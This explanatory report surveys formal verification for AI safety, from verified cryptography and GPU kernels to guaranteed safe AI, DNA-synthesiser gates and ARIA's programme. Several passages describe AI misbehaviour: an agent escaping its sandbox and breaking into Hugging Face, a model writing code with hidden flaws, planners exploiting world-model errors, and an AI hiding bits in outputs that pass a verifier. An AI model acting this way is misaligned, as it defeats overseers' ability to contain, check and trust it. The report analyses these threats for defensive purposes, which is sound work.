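### Cryptographic libraries and WireGuard

Cryptography appeals to people who verify software because the code is short, mistakes do a lot of damage, and published standards define the right answer. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company writes new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, and verifies them in the proof assistant Lean. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean automatically, so programmers don't have to write in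 a special style. Slides from Lean's developers (Lean, 2026) quote Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

The provers can come from outside the company that owns the code. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code already in use and gave the resulting theorems to two commercial AI provers, one of which was Harmonic's Aristotle. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions that Harmonic now verifies C programs and hardware designs too. A benchmark score is weaker evidence than the Signal or SymCrypt work, because in a benchmark someone else has already split the problem into pieces and stated each one.

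The High Voltage project has a harder target. Galois and Math, Inc. plan to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that set up connections for WireGuard, a program for encrypted networking. They want to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory safe. Galois will work in Rocq with mature tools, and Math, Inc. in Lean with newer ones. At seL4's pace this would take nearly three person-years, but they aim to finish in days or weeks. Galois has set out a plan but has no result yet, and it promises a detailed account of the obstacles if the proof fails.

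WireGuard is also a sensible choice because its code already runs on Linux machines around the world. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends choosing small, widely used codebases and having concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified version. If the proof succeeds without changes to WireGuard's code, users won't have to adopt a new version.

### Graphics processors and chips

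Nearly all of a large model's arithmetic happens in GPU kernels, small programs that a graphics processor runs in thousands of copies, or threads, at once. (They have nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant or an operating system.) Each thread has its own number i. Suppose thread i carries out

a[i] ← a[i] + a[i + 1].

If thread 8 updates a[8] before thread 7 reads it, thread 7 adds the wrong number. Programmers call this a data race. The result depends on timing, so a million tests may all pass despite the bug.

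A race always involves two threads, so a verifier can analyse two arbitrary threads, i and j, instead of thousands. Betts, Chong and colleagues built the tool GPUVerify on this idea in 2012. In the example, thread i reads position i + 1 and thread j writes to position j, so they clash when j = i + 1. If the kernel writes its results to a separate list, b[i] ← a[i] + a[i + 1], two threads could clash only if i = j, which is impossible because different threads have different numbers. There is therefore no race, however many threads run.

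This doesn't prove that the kernel computes the right sum. Programmers also often rewrite kernels for speed, which can change the order of addition and therefore how the result is rounded. TorchLean assumes that its GPU code is correct. Until someone verifies the kernels that real models use, a verified server would still run most of its computation in unverified code.

A chip's design file provides an exact model of the chip, but a proof about the design doesn't cover manufacturing defects in individual chips or stray particles that flip bits in memory.

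### What these proofs protect against

The clearest benefit for AI safety is protection against the theft of model weights. An attacker who can take over a model server by sending it an overlong message may be able to copy the weights. A proof of memory safety rules out that attack, but it doesn't stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights, or a thief who uses the employee's password. The protocols between secure zones, which RAND's data-centre study singled out, are good candidates for the methods that worked on Signal.

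Proofs can also make tampering harder. Developers can program a server to load only weights with a valid digital signature, and prove that no path through the program skips the check. The signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the company signed it, but it will still be valid if someone corrupted the training data before then.

Agents that look for ways out of their sandbox, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, are another reason to verify software. The helicopter is a good precedent, because its designers assumed attackers already controlled the Linux system. A verified sandbox could likewise contain an agent without any proof about the agent's intentions, provided the designers gave the agent no permission that is dangerous in itself.

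Finally, a proof could rule out faulty computation. If a model with weights w computes the function f_w, a correct server satisfies

answer(x) = f_w(x)

for every input x. Suppose the model has learned to write code with hidden flaws. A server that delivers the flawed code exactly as the model wrote it meets this specification perfectly, and one that quietly repaired the code would violate it. So even a complete proof of the software and hardware wouldn't make a badly behaved model safe. It would only ensure that the problem lies in the weights or in how people use the model.

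### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude could complete many steps of a proof but needed an expert to manage the project. The Anthropic and DeepMind results went well beyond that, and they support those who expected proofs to become cheaper. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that cheap proofs would make verification mainstream, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may come to depend on proving vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch them.

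Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that proofs have become easy to produce, but argue that the hard part is now writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with both, but they also cite evidence. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

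Theorem statements can also be wrong without anyone noticing. One AI tool was given the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 to formalise. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, an AI agent's formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. AI judges help catch bad specifications, but in a study of program specifications they missed a quarter of the failures.

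A mechanical translator such as Aeneas reduces the risk that the model differs from the code. Where there isn't one, people can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this for CPython, the program that runs most Python code. AI agents copied its functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before writing proofs. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, covering 16% of CPython, had passed a review by a second agent. The work clearly succeeded at finding bugs, producing 418 reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the copies, so how far they can be trusted for the real program depends on the tests comparing the two.

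The largest successes so far fit Tolmach and Klaus's argument well, because much of the specification already existed. "Doesn't crash" needs little explanation, zlib has a published standard, and cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before anyone tried to prove that Signal's machine code provides it. The optimists' forecasts look right for software of this kind, which includes much of what protects a model's weights. A payroll system has no such standard, so its owners would first have to decide what counts as paying everyone correctly, including an employee who changes jobs mid-month.

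## Stating the requirement and modelling the world

The neural network that interprets a driverless car's camera images is harder to specify than a payroll system. The owners of a payroll system can write down rules about hours and pay, but nobody can define with a formula the things the car's network must recognise. Faster provers don't make it easier to write that specification or to describe the streets where the car will drive.

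### Why no formula defines a pedestrian

A full specification of a pedestrian detector would have to determine whether each possible image shows a pedestrian. Engineers could start with the rule that a pedestrian has a head above a body above two legs. That rule would miss a wheelchair user and a child half hidden by a parked car, and it would accept a statue. Adding enough rules to cover such cases would mean writing the detector by hand.

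Pixels also don't always determine whether a person is in the road. A camera could record the same image from a pedestrian and from a life-size photograph of that pedestrian on the back of a van. A formula about pixels must give the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

### What robustness properties miss

Robustness properties avoid the problem because they can be stated without reference to pedestrians. They require only that the network's output stay the same for every image close to a given one, so a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies them.

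Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white line can change from black to white, which is the largest change possible. A proof for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel doesn't cover that shift, although a person would hardly notice it.

The opposite problem occurs at night. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the road behind them by at most 2/255 in every pixel. The same view without the pedestrian is then within the allowed distance, so the property requires the same answer for both images, and that answer must be wrong for one of them.

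Engineers can do better by modelling a particular change, as the wildfire team did with brightness. This works only for changes that someone has thought of and can describe mathematically. Brightness is easy to describe and blur is harder, but there is no formula for how an image changes when the person in it puts on a raincoat.

### From objects to pixels

What people want from the car is a property of scenes. Let s be a scene, camera(s) the image it produces, and prep the program that resizes and rescales that image for the network f. The requirement might be:

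if s has a pedestrian within braking distance, then f(prep(camera(s))) = "brake".

A network verifier can prove that f answers "brake" for every input in some set X. To prove the requirement, someone must also show that X contains prep(camera(s)) for every scene s that the requirement covers. Engineers can describe prep exactly because it is an ordinary program, but they have no exact formula for the camera.

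Even scaling the inputs can cause serious mistakes. Before giving a distance in feet to an ACAS Xu network, engineers subtract about 19,791 and divide by 60,261, so the range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet in property 3 becomes −0.3035 to −0.2986. An error of 0.01 in both endpoints would move the range by about 603 feet, twice its width, and the verifier would then prove the property for the wrong distances without any warning.

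The developers of Vehicle, a specification language, call the mismatch between real-world terms and a network's input numbers the embedding gap. The gap is much wider for text, as in the safeNLP queries, because nobody has a formula for telling which lists of numbers come from a real sentence.

VNN-LIB, the standard query format in the main verification competition, originally described one network at a time, with numbered inputs and outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the format precisely and lets one query refer to several networks. An engineer can now state directly that a brighter fire never scores lower, which compares two runs of the same network, or that a small network agrees with a large one. With the old format, the engineer first had to build an artificial network out of two copies. VNN-LIB 2.0 queries still describe only numbers, so someone has to convert physical quantities, such as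 distances in feet, into the values the network uses.

CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research agency CEA, works at a higher level. Engineers write the requirement, which can include the rescaling, in the language of Why3, a tool for verifying programs. CAISAR then translates it into queries for several network verifiers. If a verifier can't accept a calculation in the requirement, CAISAR can add that calculation to the network as extra layers. Vehicle also converts from real-world units, and it can pass the proved property to a proof assistant for use in a larger proof, such as one about a closed loop.

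These languages bring preprocessing into the proof but provide no model of the camera. A trained image generator can serve as that model, as in the taxiing and braking proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends the approach described earlier, stating the requirement for the whole vehicle instead of the detector. "Stay at least two metres from every person" concerns positions, so it can refer to a person without a formula for what one looks like. The proof then needs an assumption, based on tests, about how often the detector misses someone.

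### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of proof to AI systems far more capable than a braking controller. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. An output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it, and the AI can remain a black box.

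Stating the requirement and modelling the world could be easier than understanding the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A checker built only from the rules can reject every illegal move by a grandmaster-level program without any information about why the program chose it.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades them on separate scales.

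| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones or fully audited by experts | Models with a proof that they cover what physics allows; at level 5, a requirement that holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human intuition, or plain language read by a black-box AI | Hand-written rules for limited properties; logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts; AI-written parts that people have audited | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; at level 7, everything people might want |
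| Verifier (0–10) | None, or increasingly thorough testing | Testing that would eventually cover every input | A known coverage at any given time; a sound bound on the chance of failure; at level 10, a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Several proofs already reach level 9, including the ones about the taxiing aircraft. But a high level for the verifier can't make up for a low one elsewhere, and that aircraft's camera model is at level 1 because it is a trained simulator.

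They also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps justifies a confidence of

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The real figure could be lower with a capable planner. If it searches for plans that are acceptable according to the model, it may find the rare situations where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use would be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern about specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

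### The claim that only proof can control AGI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Even the most intelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible, and people can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Where no proof of safety exists, Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit the weakness.

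They would enforce this with hardware. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and drones, laboratory machines and factories would check each action against formal rules before carrying it out. They expect that most powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary, provable code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI could generate code with a proof for 82% of test problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The Signal proofs a year later dealt with much harder, real code.

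Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports developing verified software but doubts that it can replace neural networks. He expects machine learning to remain the best approach to the tasks it already does best, so people will still have to deal with its risks. For example, the best programs for recognising pedestrians are all trained networks.

The claim that only proof can provide a guarantee is almost true by definition if "guarantee" means a mathematical proof. But the proof is about a model, and a hostile AI can exploit whatever the model leaves out. The networks that misled every verifier used rounding errors that the verifiers' models omitted. The claim's practical value therefore depends on how good the world model can be.

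### A DNA synthesiser that refuses

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence that a user enters. Dalrymple and colleagues cite one that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an example of a useful goal that doesn't need a complex specification. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a more ambitious system that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro had earlier written about AI that would make only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". In reply to critics, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had in mind a list of sequences approved by something like a biosafety board.

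These proposals, together with a later one by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, amount to different requirements:

| The machine makes a sequence only if | What the proof has to model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| it matches no known pathogen on a list | The machine and its software | New pathogens, and variants the list doesn't match |
| a safety board has signed it | The machine, its software and the signatures | Mistakes by the board |
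| it can't help a virus enter a human cell | How proteins interact at the cell's surface | Harm by other routes |
| it is safe for humans | Human biology | Errors in the model or in the definition of "safe" |

The first two requirements look achievable because the machine only has to compare text or check a digital signature, much as the shop's refund gate compares numbers. The proof involves no biology, since the people who write the list or sign the sequences have already made the biological judgements.

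The other two are much harder, and most of the published debate is about them. The complaint that critics were attacking a straw man is fair if the proposal was a list. But the phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests the last row of the table, so the critics had some reason to read the proposal that way.

### Objections from biology, and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that nobody can model biology well enough. One of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can last for years. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches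 the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. To screen DNA, she proposes checking every protein that a virus could make against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, since cautious abstractions often rule out safe cases too.

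Suppose the virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces. Checking all 90,000 pairs would take far less work than simulating a body. But each pair needs a proof that it can't let the virus into a cell, and biologists have no general way to produce one. Some viruses, such as herpes simplex, also use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking pairs may not be enough. Ammann accepts that her wider plan, which includes a database of antibodies and monitoring for outbreaks, is beyond current capabilities. Her reply offers an easier alternative to whole-body simulation, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

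Dickson next objects that even a perfect model needs data on the starting state. Google scientists mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need this much data. The proof about the cart on the level track supports her, since it covers every starting position within 0.1 metres of the middle, so nobody has to measure the cart's exact starting position.

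That only works if the range is narrow enough. If the track ends one metre from the middle but the cart could start up to two metres away, no proof is possible. Similarly, a model broad enough to cover every human body, including those with weak immune systems, might make it impossible to prove any sequence safe.

Dickson also points out that a sequence can do harm in other ways, such as when someone uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to insert it directly into human cells. Ammann's check doesn't cover this because no virus has to enter the cell. An approved list partly covers it, since the machine rejects unapproved sequences whatever the buyer plans to do with them, but the board still has to think of that use before it approves a sequence.

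Dickson asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase a device's secret keys if someone tampers with it. These measures would make it harder to swap or alter a machine, but people would still have to trust the hardware. They also wouldn't stop someone from building a synthesiser without any checks, which is a problem for law and policing.

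### How far the approach could reach

An AI might hide information in an output that passes every check. If 1,024 designs are all acceptable, its choice among them can carry ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For a design problem, this would mean adding rules, such as choosing the shortest acceptable sequence and breaking ties alphabetically, until only one answer remains.

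Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI a poor fit for chatbots, for problems that depend on what one particular person does, and for chaotic systems. She thinks it suits power grids, supply chains and similar areas that scientists understand well. Critics have complained that advocates describe narrow areas like these when they argue that the approach is feasible, but every powerful AI system when they argue that it is necessary. This seems a fair criticism of the case as a whole, though Ammann claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro do.

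Dickson uses a Mars landing to show how little a narrow proof may cover. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance lander, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate to roughly 40%. Ammann rightly replies that securing the world's critical software would be valuable even if proofs never covered the physical world. Software also probably makes up a much larger share of the risk when the threat is hacking.

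Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find surprising cases for people to review. So far, the evidence favors Dickson's view, since AI systems have become much better at writing proofs than at writing faithful specifications.

### What undecidability rules out

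Some researchers argue that advanced AI is mathematically impossible to verify. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The same limit applies to safety. For any program P, imagine a program Q that runs P in isolation and deletes the user's files if P stops. Q is dangerous exactly when P stops, so a checker that could always recognise dangerous programs could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs share or none has.

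*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on Rice's theorem and argues that the same obstacle returns when an AI modifies itself or when a more capable AI does the checking. The paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to answer the objection that real computers are finite. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures.

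But that theorem covers finite structures of every size at once. A single computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a verifier could in principle check them all. In practice, any real computer has too many states to check one by one, a problem known as state explosion, but a good abstraction or invariant can sometimes make this unnecessary.

These theorems rule out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. A verifier that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and engineers can write programs that it can handle. Omohundro replies to critics that people don't need to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems to be verifiable. A gatekeeper can reject any program that lacks a proof, though it would then also reject harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove safe. This is a serious drawback for today's large networks because nobody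 can prove that they are safe overall, so the practical choice is to prove something about a gate around them.

In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt. The proof is in a paper by one of its scientists, which appeared in a journal the month before. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and considers statements of this form:

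every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits,

where x is a prompt that the guardrails should block. There are infinitely many such prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for some x.

Suppose a checker could prove one of these statements. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proved statement, and output the x in it. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part has a million bits and n is two million, the program has about 1,000,021 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than two million bits. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can't prove any such statement.

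The theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A guardrail can block or allow a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem also applies to the checker of a guardrail that blocks every prompt, or of one that accepts only ten approved questions, yet neither lets an attack through.

The conclusion may still be right for chatbots that accept any text, and there is good practical evidence for it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. That evidence is enough to support NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and limit the damage from attacks that succeed. A gate on actions, like the one on the shop's refunds, is one way to limit the damage.

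### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

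In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann, now the programme's director, explains why the programme changed. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million of planned funding from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

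The loss of hope for an agreement seems the more important change. A gatekeeper protects the public from powerful AI only if every developer of such AI uses one, but a verified power grid is harder to attack even if developers elsewhere release AI with no guarantees.

Ammann measures progress by scope and scale. Scope is the range of systems people can model and verify. It widens as methods move from discrete to continuous states, from certain to uncertain behaviour, and from pure software to systems with physical and learned parts. Scale is how close the verified result is to real use, from toy examples to whole systems that stay verified through updates and attacks.

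The Signal proofs are strong on scale, since they cover machine code from a widely used library, but they cover only software. The vancomycin proof is wider in scope because it includes a neural network and a patient whose state changes continuously, but it is small, with five inputs and a body modelled as one compartment. Making proofs easier to produce mostly helps with scale. To widen the scope, ARIA is funding a common mathematical language that could combine differential equations, probabilities, software and neural networks in one model. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model behind modern databases.

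The plan leaves the most important judgements to people. As AI agents produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is also paying for tools that help people write and audit them. Another strand covers who should choose the acceptable level of risk and Dickson's question of how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in front of them. As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important uses to come afterwards, when other people build on the tools.
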